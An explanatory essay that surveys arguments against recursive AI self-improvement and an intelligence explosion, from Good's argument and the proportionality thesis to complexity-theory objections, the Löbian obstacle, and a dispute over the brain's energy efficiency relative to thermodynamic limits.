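# Arguments that recursive self-improvement of AI is infeasible, and what they assume

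## What would self-improving AI have to do, and what exactly do sceptics deny?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are better at building AI in turn. If the process speeds up and carries AI far beyond human ability in a short time, it is called an intelligence explosion. Foom is the informal name for the fastest version, which would take days or weeks.

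The idea of recursive self-improvement dates from the 1960s, but it remained a thought experiment until recently because no machine could do AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a field divided over whether recursive improvement is possible, when it might come and how risky it would be. The dispute is usually about what a slightly superhuman AI, meaning one a little better than the best human researchers at designing AI, could do next.

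### Good's argument and its hidden step

The original argument comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes and analyses the key passage in *The Singularity* (2010). The steps of the argument are as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
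2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. Machine intelligence would therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". He did not state step 4 in that passage, but he plainly had it in mind, since he predicted in the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones.

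Chalmers fills in step 4 by supposing that humans build a machine more intelligent than they are. The machine is a better designer than they are, so it can build something more intelligent than the best machine humans can build. Since humans built it, it can therefore build something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to the one after that.

This yields an endless series of machines, each better than the last, but that doesn't establish the conclusion. The improvements can shrink and add up to very little, as in Chalmers's example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Getting from step 4 to step 5 requires each gain in intelligence to produce another at least as large. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most crucial in the argument. It could fail because intelligence has an upper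 limit, because returns diminish, or because more intelligent systems turn out not to be better designers.

Chalmers still finds the thesis fairly plausible. He suggests that the difference between Turing and an average person is small on any absolute scale, yet Turing helped to produce the computer and the average person would have produced nothing of importance. But this comparison concerns a single step, taken when computing was new, and is weak evidence about the tenth or fiftieth step. A better point in the thesis's favour is that it need not hold for ever. If a hundred gains of the required size are enough for superintelligence, the argument requires only a hundred rounds.

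### A toy loop

A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on the hidden step. Suppose the first improvement adds 10 points on some scale of ability, and each improvement enables a further one *k* times its size. The total gain is

10 × (1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …)

If *k* is below 1, the sum approaches a limit of 10 / (1 − *k*). With *k* = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total never passes 20. (If the gains in Chalmers's example compound as percentages, the machine ends up about 21% above its starting level.) If *k* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

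| *k* | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 30 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 96 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 | none |
| 1.1 | 159 | 1,645 | none |
| 1.5 | 1,133 | 3.8 million | none |

The loop in the row for 0.9 fades, so it counts as a failure of the proportionality thesis, but its improvements still add up to ten times the first one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who did most to popularise foom, borrowed *k* from nuclear engineering in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by causing fissions. He describes three regimes for AI. If *k* is below 1, the result is a "fizzle", in which even millions of artificial geniuses accomplish only a little more than a single one would. If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is a "combustion", which resembles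 the steady growth of the world economy. An "explosion" needs *k* well above 1.

The same example shows that *k* leaves out time. The first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, ran at *k* = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the corresponding delay is the time it takes to get from one system to the better system it helps to build, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the generation time. It might be short for a change to the software around an existing model, but it is much longer for a new model, since Chan and colleagues put the largest training runs at three months or more.

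The toy loop is unrealistic because it holds *k* fixed. No physical quantity grows without limit, and according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, probably no one working on such models believes otherwise. A real loop would look like an S-curve, rising steeply at first and eventually levelling off. The main question is therefore how far AI gets before *k* drops below 1. Economists approach it by estimating a related quantity, the returns to research (*r*), which also has a threshold at 1.

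### Counting computation

Much of the argument about ceilings and speeds uses computing terms. The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs a developer uses to train a model, that is, to adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. These totals are enormous, so people compare them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and six are a factor of a million.

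Jacob Cannell, an engineer with a background in deep learning and graphics chips, estimated in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP, and that a high-end AI chip could perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At full speed, one such chip would need roughly 300 years to train GPT-4, and ten thousand would need about twelve days.

Software efficiency is how much capability a system gets from a given amount of computation, through its algorithms, data and design. If a new training method lets a developer match GPT-4 with 10²⁴ FLOP where the old one took 10²⁵, software efficiency has risen tenfold. The developer can then train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, or use the same amount as before to train a better one. An AI doing its own research would face a similar choice between running more copies of itself and building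 a more capable successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that many recent models of self-improvement cover only the growing number of copies. These models may therefore understate what self-improvement could achieve.

### Three places to look for gains

Cannell is a sceptic about foom, and the essay offers a convenient way to set out what foom would need. It treats the intelligence of a system as a product:

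intelligence = (intelligence per operation) × (operations per joule) × (joules)

A joule is a unit of energy. Dollars can replace joules throughout, and whichever budget, energy or money, gives the smaller result sets the limit. Better software raises the first factor, better hardware raises the second, and acquiring more hardware and the power to run it raises the third.

The factors multiply, so a hundredfold gain in software, a tenfold gain in chips and a thousandfold increase in the number of chips would together make a millionfold gain. A sceptic who says that a millionfold gain is out of reach therefore has to argue that all three factors are limited, not just that one of them is nearly exhausted.

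The three also move at different speeds. Chan and colleagues observe that a developer can use an improved AI system for the next round of research almost immediately, while better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. This is why so much of the debate concerns software, which is also where Cannell sees most of the uncertainty about very rapid gains.

This product is a bookkeeping device, not a law of nature. The intelligence gained per operation may fall as the number of operations grows. Yudkowsky's case for the fizzle rests on this possibility: if a task needs exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance, then a million times the computation yields only a handful of steps. Having a million times more computation is different from being a million times more intelligent, which has no agreed meaning. In chess, for example, programs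 have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard scale for players, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

### Four different denials

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts objections to recursive self-improvement into bottlenecks, limits on feasibility, doubts about growth assumptions and flaws in arguments for catastrophic risk. It also helps to sort them by what they deny, because the same bottleneck can support claims of very different strength.

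The boldest claim is that self-improvement is impossible in principle: no system can ever build one more capable than itself. Establishing this would take something like a mathematical proof, and one clear counterexample would refute it. AI has already improved some of the components developers use to build AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites systems that found better methods for training neural networks, in 2016, and a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices, in 2022. These systems improved only components, and people did most of the surrounding work, so they fall short of a machine that designs a smarter machine, but they make it hard to maintain that self-improvement cannot happen at all.

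Other sceptics accept that AI can improve itself but deny that there is much headroom, meaning distance between present performance and the best possible. If they were right, improvement would stop soon, whatever its speed. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to bring humans close to the upper limit of intelligence. The headroom argument is stronger when it concerns a single factor, as when Cannell argues that the brain already uses energy about as well as a practical computer could, but a limit on one factor still leaves room for gains from others. When a reader of Cannell's earlier essay, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), objected that an AI could simply build a brain the size of a factory, Cannell agreed that brute force can partly overcome a limit on efficiency.

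Another claim is that AI cannot improve quickly, however much room it has to improve. Cannell's remarks on hardware are an example, because new chips take months or years to arrive and foom would have to happen within days or weeks. This argument doesn't imply a low ceiling, and would still hold if AI became a million times more capable over thirty years.

Finally, a sceptic may hold that the loop runs but fades, which in the toy model means that *k* is below 1 or soon falls below it. The philosopher David Thorstad defends such a view in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and says explicitly that the case against the singularity does not show it to be physically impossible. Thorstad disputes the assumption that growth will keep accelerating across several orders of magnitude, using world population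 as an example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that accelerating growth would make it infinite in 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. The example shows that rapid early growth does not guarantee sustained acceleration, although it does not show where AI's growth would level off.

Whether a loop fades is independent of how fast it runs, though the two are easy to confuse. A loop with *k* = 0.9 and one-day rounds fades, yet it would produce nearly all of its tenfold total within a month. A loop with *k* = 1.1 and ten-year rounds never fades, but it would complete only thirty rounds in three centuries.

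### What a case against foom leaves standing

Cannell defines foom as a rise of many orders of magnitude within days or hours, and judges it "possible but unlikely". An argument that rules out foom may have no bearing on slower growth. Gaining a factor of a million in five days would take about twenty doublings, one every six hours. Gaining a factor of a hundred in a year takes fewer than seven, one every 55 days or so, which is some two hundred times slower. If that pace continued, the gain would still reach a factor of a million in three years. A commenter on Cannell's second essay drew much the same contrast, expecting about two orders of magnitude over six to twelve months and doubting stories of four or more in the first few days.

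Whether the slower process counts as an "explosion" depends on the definition, so two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is coming. Chan and colleagues apply the term to any dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, so a year of hundredfold growth could well qualify. Thorstad's definition is stricter. His example of growth too slow to count is intelligence doubling every two years, which would be a thousandfold rise in twenty years.

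Many sceptics accept more of the picture than the word "sceptic" suggests. The philosopher Dan Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to them, argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that their strongest arguments dispute the speed and scale of change but not its direction. In the comments on the first essay, for example, Cannell calls it "obvious we will end up with AIs much smarter than humans", mainly because they will run faster and use far more power. The essay also warns that such systems could still end humanity by slowly out-competing people in the economy.

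## Does mathematics rule out self-improvement?

Several people have tried to prove that no system can build one more capable than itself. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collected more than a dozen obstacles to self-improvement. The shortest is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem X. If it rewrites itself and the new version solves X, then the rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve X. That contradicts the assumption, so no program can give itself the ability to solve X.

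This argument uses "can solve" in two senses. In the first, a program can solve whatever it would eventually solve after any amount of rewriting, so rewriting adds nothing by definition. In the second, which is what people mean when they ask whether an AI is getting better, a program can solve what it could solve now in the time available, and rewriting can change that. The same proof would show that someone who can't do calculus could never teach it to themselves. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* mocks this reasoning with the line "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist".

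Yampolskiy's definition of recursive self-improvement is also unusually demanding. It covers only systems that escape diminishing returns and make ever larger improvements, so it excludes a loop that produces a thousandfold gain and then levels off. His longer treatment, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), gives an example of a loop that fails early. A program that speeds up other programs might make itself 20% faster on the first pass, 3% faster on the second, and soon no faster at all. But such a program applies the same fixed set of optimizations each time, whereas an AI researcher would look for new ones.

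### Does P ≠ NP block every method of improvement?

A more serious argument comes from the theory of which problems computers can solve quickly. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. A quick method for any of the hardest problems in NP, called NP-complete problems, would give a quick method for all of NP. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, in which case no such method exists.

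Chalmers argued that AI would surpass humans if people built it by an "extendible method", one that they could easily improve to get more intelligent systems. McDermott (2012) replied in *Theorem (informal statement)* that no extendible method exists unless P = NP. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon answered him in a book chapter, which Muehlhauser quotes in the online discussion *Anyone have any questions for David Chalmers?*. They point out that McDermott's formal version of an extendible method requires the program at each step to solve every problem of a given size in an NP-complete class in polynomial time. An intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, who cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently either. Muehlhauser reports that McDermott agreed with this rebuttal.

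The theorem may well be sound, but it concerns a kind of improvement that nobody needs. McDermott also objected that Chalmers had not shown that any actual method is extendible enough, and the rebuttal doesn't address this. Chalmers replied that the argument needs only a small, finite amount of extendibility, enough to get from human-level AI to something slightly better. After that, more intelligent systems would find new methods of their own. The argument then depends again on the proportionality thesis, for which Chalmers admits he has no knockdown argument.

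The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord made a similar argument from computability, the study of what computers can solve given unlimited time. He argued that ordinary computers can never create machines that solve problems no ordinary computer can solve. Chalmers answered that intelligence is not the same as computational class. If human brains are equivalent to ordinary computers, mice, apes and Einstein all belong to one class, and there is no reason to think Einstein is near the top of it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes from a recent theorem of this type that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different claims.

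### Can a closed program gain information?

Matt Mahoney's argument measures a program by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose that program P₁ writes P₂, P₂ writes P₃ and so on, with no randomness and no information from outside. Anyone who wants to reproduce the *n*th program needs only three things:

1. the first program, P₁;
2. a short instruction to run it and then keep running whatever comes out;
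3. the number *n*, which says when to stop.

Writing *n* in binary takes about log₂ *n* bits, so

complexity of Pₙ ≤ complexity of P₁ + log₂ *n* + a small overhead.

A million rewrites therefore add about 20 bits, and a trillion add about 40, enough to store five letters of plain text. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

The bound is a theorem, but Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of ability. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. If any random choices come from a fixed seed, AlphaZero after one game and AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games have almost the same complexity, because their code differs only in the few characters that set the number of games. Yet after one game AlphaZero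 plays Go like a beginner, and after 10²⁰ it is far stronger. All of that strength was implicit in the rules and the learning procedure, but a player who wants a good move today needs the version that has already trained. Kolmogorov complexity leaves out running time, which is much of what self-improvement is supposed to save.

High complexity isn't sufficient for ability either. Yudkowsky notes that a few million random changes to a program would raise its complexity enormously without making it any better.

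A related theorem does connect a program's complexity to its ability. No program can solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish, for all programs much larger than itself. Yudkowsky points out that any ceiling this puts on self-improvement is only a very loose upper bound. He would already be astonished by a 500-state machine that solved the problem for every machine of up to 50 states.

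Mahoney's argument contains the important truth that thinking cannot replace observation. If someone flips a coin out of sight, a more intelligent successor won't know how it landed. But Mahoney defines recursive self-improvement in a way that excludes observation. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), Mahoney asks for a model in which agents improve without outside information on how to do so. A later message, which Denis (2008) quotes in *Re: A model of RSI*, explicitly excludes machine learning, human education and evolution. A real AI developer collects data, runs experiments and measures the results, so the bound does not apply to it. Mathematics doesn't determine how fast this outside information arrives.

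Zenil (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, revives the information argument and applies it to today's language models. The argument rests partly on the data-processing inequality, the result that processing a signal can never increase the information it carries about its source. A model that trains only on its own output therefore learns nothing new about the world. Zenil concludes that a credible self-improving system must build explicit structures, such as programs or equations, and test them against something other than its own learned patterns. This is a requirement for the system's design, not a proof that self-improvement is impossible, and Zenil accepts that a neural network could meet it. An AI that writes code, runs it and keeps what works already seems to meet it, at least in part.

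### Can an AI trust its successor?

A careful AI might refuse to build a successor until it had proved that the successor would behave well. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for such an AI. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem as follows: if a sufficiently strong logical system proves "if X is provable, then X", it also proves X.

Suppose the AI and its successor reason in the same system, and the successor will take any action it can prove safe. The AI cannot check all those future proofs in advance, so it needs to prove a general guarantee: whenever the system proves an action safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this guarantee would also prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones. A sound system therefore cannot prove the guarantee. The AI can prove it only for a successor that reasons in a weaker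 system, and that successor can prove it only for one weaker still. Hibbard (2014) calls this decline the "Löbian obstacle" in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*.

Logicians have found ways around parts of the problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and offers two that avoid this.

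But the obstacle affects only an AI that requires proof. As Hibbard observes, AI succeeded after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. Human engineers have never proved that their own reasoning is sound or that a new model will be better than the old one. They test the new model and keep it if it does well.

Testing updates before adopting them also has a proven limit. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a "gate", an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed update. They prove that no gate that always finishes can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else. Their proof constructs a candidate update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. The limit also applies to gates that use randomness, even if they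 may err up to a third of the time on each candidate. The result is close to Rice's theorem, which is on Yampolskiy's list and implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour.

The theorem is about a gate that must judge every conceivable candidate correctly. Progress requires much less, since a developer who misses some improvements can still make others. Suppose the current program outputs 0 and a better one would output 1. A gate could run each candidate for a million steps and accept it only if it had output 1 by then. This gate never accepts a bad update, but it rejects good ones that take longer. The treacherous candidate is one of these, since it has to run the whole gate before giving an answer.

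Moser and colleagues likewise show that the guarantees hold again when the tests have a time limit and the list of proposals is finite, but only for the score that the tests measure. They also construct a series of updates that each raise the measured score while lowering the true one. Yampolskiy similarly worries that harmless-looking bugs could build up over generations until the system fails. This danger could make a self-improvement loop fade or go wrong, but its seriousness depends on how good the tests are, so it gives no general reason to expect failure. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion about the formal obstacles as a group, finding that they constrain recursive self-improvement without ruling it out.

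### What if designing minds gets steeply harder?

The technologist Ramez Naam argues by analogy, not proof, in "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears". He notes that many real problems require disproportionately more computation as they grow. Chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. Naam then supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. On that assumption, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

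The pseudonymous writer Gwern quotes this passage in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and objects that the AI could copy itself, which would give a successor 100% as intelligent. The 70% figure also conflicts with the premise that a human team at level 1 built an AI at level 2. The figure seems to come from assuming that a mind at level 1 can design only another at level 1, so that a mind at level 2 can reach √2, or about 1.41. On that assumption, the human team could never have built the AI.

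A follow-up post by Naam avoids this by assuming that a mind at level 1 can create one at level 2. If the difficulty of reaching a level rises as that level to the power *a*, and each mind puts in the same time on the same hardware, a natural rule is

next level = 2 × (present level)^(1/*a*)

| Exponent *a* | Level after 10 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | none |
| 1.1 | 108 | 2,048 |
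| 1.5 | 7.7 | 8 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Naam is right that almost any exponent above 1 prevents a runaway. But the ceiling may be just above the first AI or a thousand times higher, depending on a number that nobody has measured. The ceiling also assumes fixed resources, as Gwern complains. If *a* is 2 and each generation can put in a thousand times the effort, for example by running more copies, the ceiling rises from 4 to 4,000. Naam's case is much stronger if difficulty grows exponentially, because even a huge increase in effort then adds only a few more levels.

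Gwern's main reply is that the discouraging results in complexity theory usually concern exact solutions in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of an intractable problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow lines or barcodes on the floor, and an AI designer similarly doesn't have to solve the hardest version of a design problem.

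Gwern also argues that small advantages can decide contests. In 2016 the chess engine Komodo had a rating of about 3358, and Magnus Carlsen's peak was about 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If that is treated as its chance of winning each game, Komodo has about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. This is a good reason to take a slightly superhuman AI seriously, but it does little to support an intelligence explosion, because beating a rival at chess doesn't make the next chess program easier to write. The replies about approximation and extra resources bear more directly on whether the self-improvement loop continues.

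### Felten's argument from chess

Ed Felten, a computer scientist, also starts from chess, in a post for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. The linear rise in chess ratings took exponential growth in both computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms. Felten asks what would happen if designing machines were like that, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence brought only linear gains in its ability to design others. Intelligence *I* would then grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

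d*I*/d*t* = *c* log *I*

The solution grows roughly like *T* log *T*, where *T* is the time elapsed. If *I* = *cT* log *T*, its rate of growth is *c*(log *T* + 1), and log *I* is close to log *T* when *T* is large, so the two sides of the equation nearly match. With *c* = 1, natural logarithms and a starting intelligence of about 2.7, intelligence reaches roughly 7,800 after a thousand units of time and 15.5 million after a million. Between those dates, intelligence rises almost two thousandfold, but the rate of gain less than doubles, from about 9 per unit of time to 16.6.

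The mathematics is correct, and it describes growth that accelerates slowly but never stops. Each unit of time brings a slightly larger gain than the last, so in the toy loop *k* would stay just above 1. The equation doesn't set the length of a unit of time, which could be a day or a decade.

The premise is harder to defend. In chess, the logarithm relates playing strength to computing power and algorithms. Felten's equation puts intelligence in both roles, as the thing that improves and as the skill that improves it. Suppose instead that *C* is a machine's effective computing power and that its design skill is log *C*, as in chess. If a designer's skill determines the *amount* added to *C* each year, then *C* follows Felten's equation. If it determines the *percentage* added, then

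d*C*/d*t* = *C* log *C*

and design skill itself grows exponentially. The same chess data fit both rules, and only one of them rules out an explosion.

To justify the premise, Felten would need evidence that better designers add larger fixed amounts rather than larger percentages. Felten reports that computing power grew 60% a year over several decades, which suggests percentages, although a growing workforce may explain part of that growth. Felten concedes that "We can't know for sure", but finds diminishing returns very plausible and leaves the burden of proof with those who expect an explosion.

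### Is human intelligence already universal?

All ordinary computers can compute the same things, given enough time and memory. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether learning has a similar threshold of "universality", above which a system can improve itself without limit.

Hall first presents the arguments against self-improvement. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimp-level AI, and humans may have a similar limit. Early learning programs such as AM and Eurisko started promisingly and then stalled. There is also a theoretical argument that every learner needs built-in assumptions, and that stronger assumptions make it learn faster but narrow the range of what it can learn. Yampolskiy cites the related No Free Lunch theorems, which show that no search method beats any other on average over all possible problems. But an AI that improves AI faces a much smaller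 set of problems, with plenty of structure to exploit.

Hall is most persuaded by the example of the scientific community. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, run out of memory and die, but science as a whole has repeatedly replaced its assumptions and shows no obvious upper limit. Hall reasons that if people can build one human-level AI, they can build a community of them, which would be universal. This argument rests on history rather than mathematical proof, and four centuries of progress cannot show that progress has no limit. But it does count against the idea that human-level minds are too limited to keep improving on their own work.

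Universality would not settle how fast an AI could improve itself. Gwern imagines that an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years could perhaps come to understand human civilisation, though no ant ever will. Hall expected a slow takeoff, because AIs would first have to reach the level of research scientists and then form a community. Hall also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it. A community of AIs is also quicker to form than a community of people, because once one AI is good enough, its developer can copy it as many times as the available hardware allows.

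## Are brains and chips already close to the physical limits of computing?

Even if no theorem rules out self-improvement, the hardware that runs an AI might have little room to improve. Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that how much room there is depends on how energy-efficient the human brain already is. If the brain is about a million times less efficient than the practical limits allow, chips could keep improving by about that factor after they matched it. Cannell estimates that this would take perhaps two decades at the usual pace, and that an intelligence explosion could make it much faster. If the brain is already near the limits, an AI that matches it has already made most of the possible gains.

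### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible physical states have become one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states cannot fall, so the number must rise somewhere else, which in practice means that the surroundings warm up. The least heat that erasing one bit can release is

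*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 K, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists often express such tiny amounts in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the limit is a little under 0.02 eV.

This limit applies only to erasing information. If a computer adds two 8-bit numbers and then discards the originals, it has erased about eight bits and must use at least the minimum energy for each. A calculation that erased nothing would have no minimum energy use.

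### Half a million times worse, or nearly as good as possible?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. His reason was that a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its fibres before it can fire again.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* distinguishes two possible meanings of Yudkowsky's claim about the brain's efficiency. He might mean that the brain is far from the Pareto frontier, so that an engineer could match it with a millionth of the energy and give up nothing important. A design is on the frontier if nothing about it can improve without something else getting worse, as when a heavier car is safer but burns more fuel. Or he might mean only that the brain is far from an ideal machine that nobody knows how to build. Cannell, who wrote the piece, thinks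 the first claim is false, and that the second is true but doesn't support the case for foom.

The disagreement comes down to a short calculation. The brain's basic operation takes place at a synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. The synapse strengthens or weakens the signal, which is roughly a multiplication. Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ of these operations a second on 10 watts:

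10 watts ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or about 620,000 eV

A millionth of that is about 0.6 eV, enough to erase about 34 bits at the Landauer limit. Whether a machine could do a synapse's work with 0.6 eV depends on how many reliable bit erasures and how much wiring the work requires.

Cannell arrives at a far higher minimum energy by adding three requirements. The first is reliability. A switch that operates on 0.02 eV gives the wrong result 49% of the time, because random thermal motion is about as strong as the signal. At 0.1 eV the error rate is about 1%, and at 1 eV errors are extremely rare. A reliable bit therefore needs about fifty times the Landauer limit.

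Precision also requires energy. Cannell estimates that the more precise synapses do the equivalent of multiplying 8-bit numbers. They use an analog signal, where the number of ions that cross a membrane represents the value. Ions move randomly, so a few of them give only an imprecise value, and 8-bit precision takes about 100,000. At 0.1 eV per ion, that is 10,000 eV.

The third use of energy is wiring. Cannell treats a nerve fibre or metal wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, and estimates that moving a bit through each one takes between 0.1 and 1 eV. This adds up to between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. Together, the three uses of energy account for roughly a tenth of the brain's 10 watts, so Cannell concludes that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size.

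*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, disputes each of these energy requirements. A reliable bit may need 1 eV to hold its value, but an ideal machine could recover most of that energy when it erased the bit, so only the Landauer minimum would turn into heat. Multiplication doesn't have to be analog, and a digital machine at the limit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using about 0.32 eV. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

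Each set of assumptions gives a very different verdict on the same 620,000 eV:

| Assumed minimum for one synaptic operation | Energy (eV) | How many times more the brain uses |
|---|---|---|
| One bit erased at the Landauer limit | 0.019 | 34 million |
| Ideal 8-bit digital multiplication (DaemonicSigil) | 0.32 | 2 million |
| One reliable bit, with none of its energy recovered | 1 | 620,000 |
| 8-bit analog multiplication (Cannell) | 10,000 | 60 |
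| The same, with 1 watt for the brain's wiring (Cannell) | 72,000 | 9 |

Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is about right if a synaptic operation counts as one reliable bit, but it understates the brain's inefficiency if the comparison is with an ideal digital machine.

Cannell replied that the claim had only ever been about conventional computers, which do turn all of a bit's energy into heat, and agreed to say so more carefully in future. This concession was significant because, as DaemonicSigil had pointed out, thermodynamics has more authority than engineering forecasts, since its laws have survived every revolution in physics. A claim that superconducting wires are impractical may well be correct, but a clever inventor could prove it wrong.

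Cannell's best evidence is that 100,000 charge carriers is close to neuroscientists' estimates of how many ions cross the membrane in a typical synaptic signal. That suggests synapses don't use many more ions than they need. But it only explains why a synapse that signals with ions needs so many, and is no reason to think a computer should multiply in the same way.

Other scientists doubt that the brain is near the fundamental limit. The physicist Jess Riedel told the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy that this is very unlikely, and noted that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). Open Philanthropy also interviewed a Professor Kaplan, who compared using Landauer's principle to bound the brain's computation with using the world's population to bound the number of fraudulent votes in an American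 election, which gives a valid but very loose bound.

A commenter on the contest's results pointed out another problem with counting synaptic operations. They are internal events, so a user can't measure them from outside as they can FLOPs, by putting numbers in and checking that the right answer comes out. Even if every synapse were perfectly efficient, the brain's algorithms might still use far more synaptic operations than its thinking requires.

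### The contest to check Cannell's numbers

In April 2023 a reader announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. The reader thought Cannell's analysis was important and was surprised that so few people had examined it. At the time, the reader was unconvinced by DaemonicSigil, who seemed to be falling back on the weaker claim that exotic computers might one day do better.

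The contest drew more than a hundred detailed comments, and much of the argument was about wires. Cannell's model predicts that moving a bit one millimetre costs at least 10 femtojoules, and about 100 for ordinary signalling (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Real chips do use between 10 and 100, which looks like a success for the model. But a contestant called spxtr worked out the figures for a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long:

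1. One watt of signal goes in at one end, and 0.094 watts come out at the other, so the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat.
2. Given the random electrical noise in a cable at 100 °C, the signal that arrives can carry about 160 billion bits a second.
3. The loss per bit is therefore about 5.7 × 10⁻¹² joules over 100,000 millimetres, or less than 0.06 femtojoules per millimetre.

That is nearly 200 times below Cannell's supposed minimum. Steven Byrnes, another contestant, explained why the model fails. Landauer's argument applies when a process merges different possible states into one. In a short wire, the voltage rises everywhere at practically the same time, so neighbouring segments never hold different values and there are no separate states to merge.

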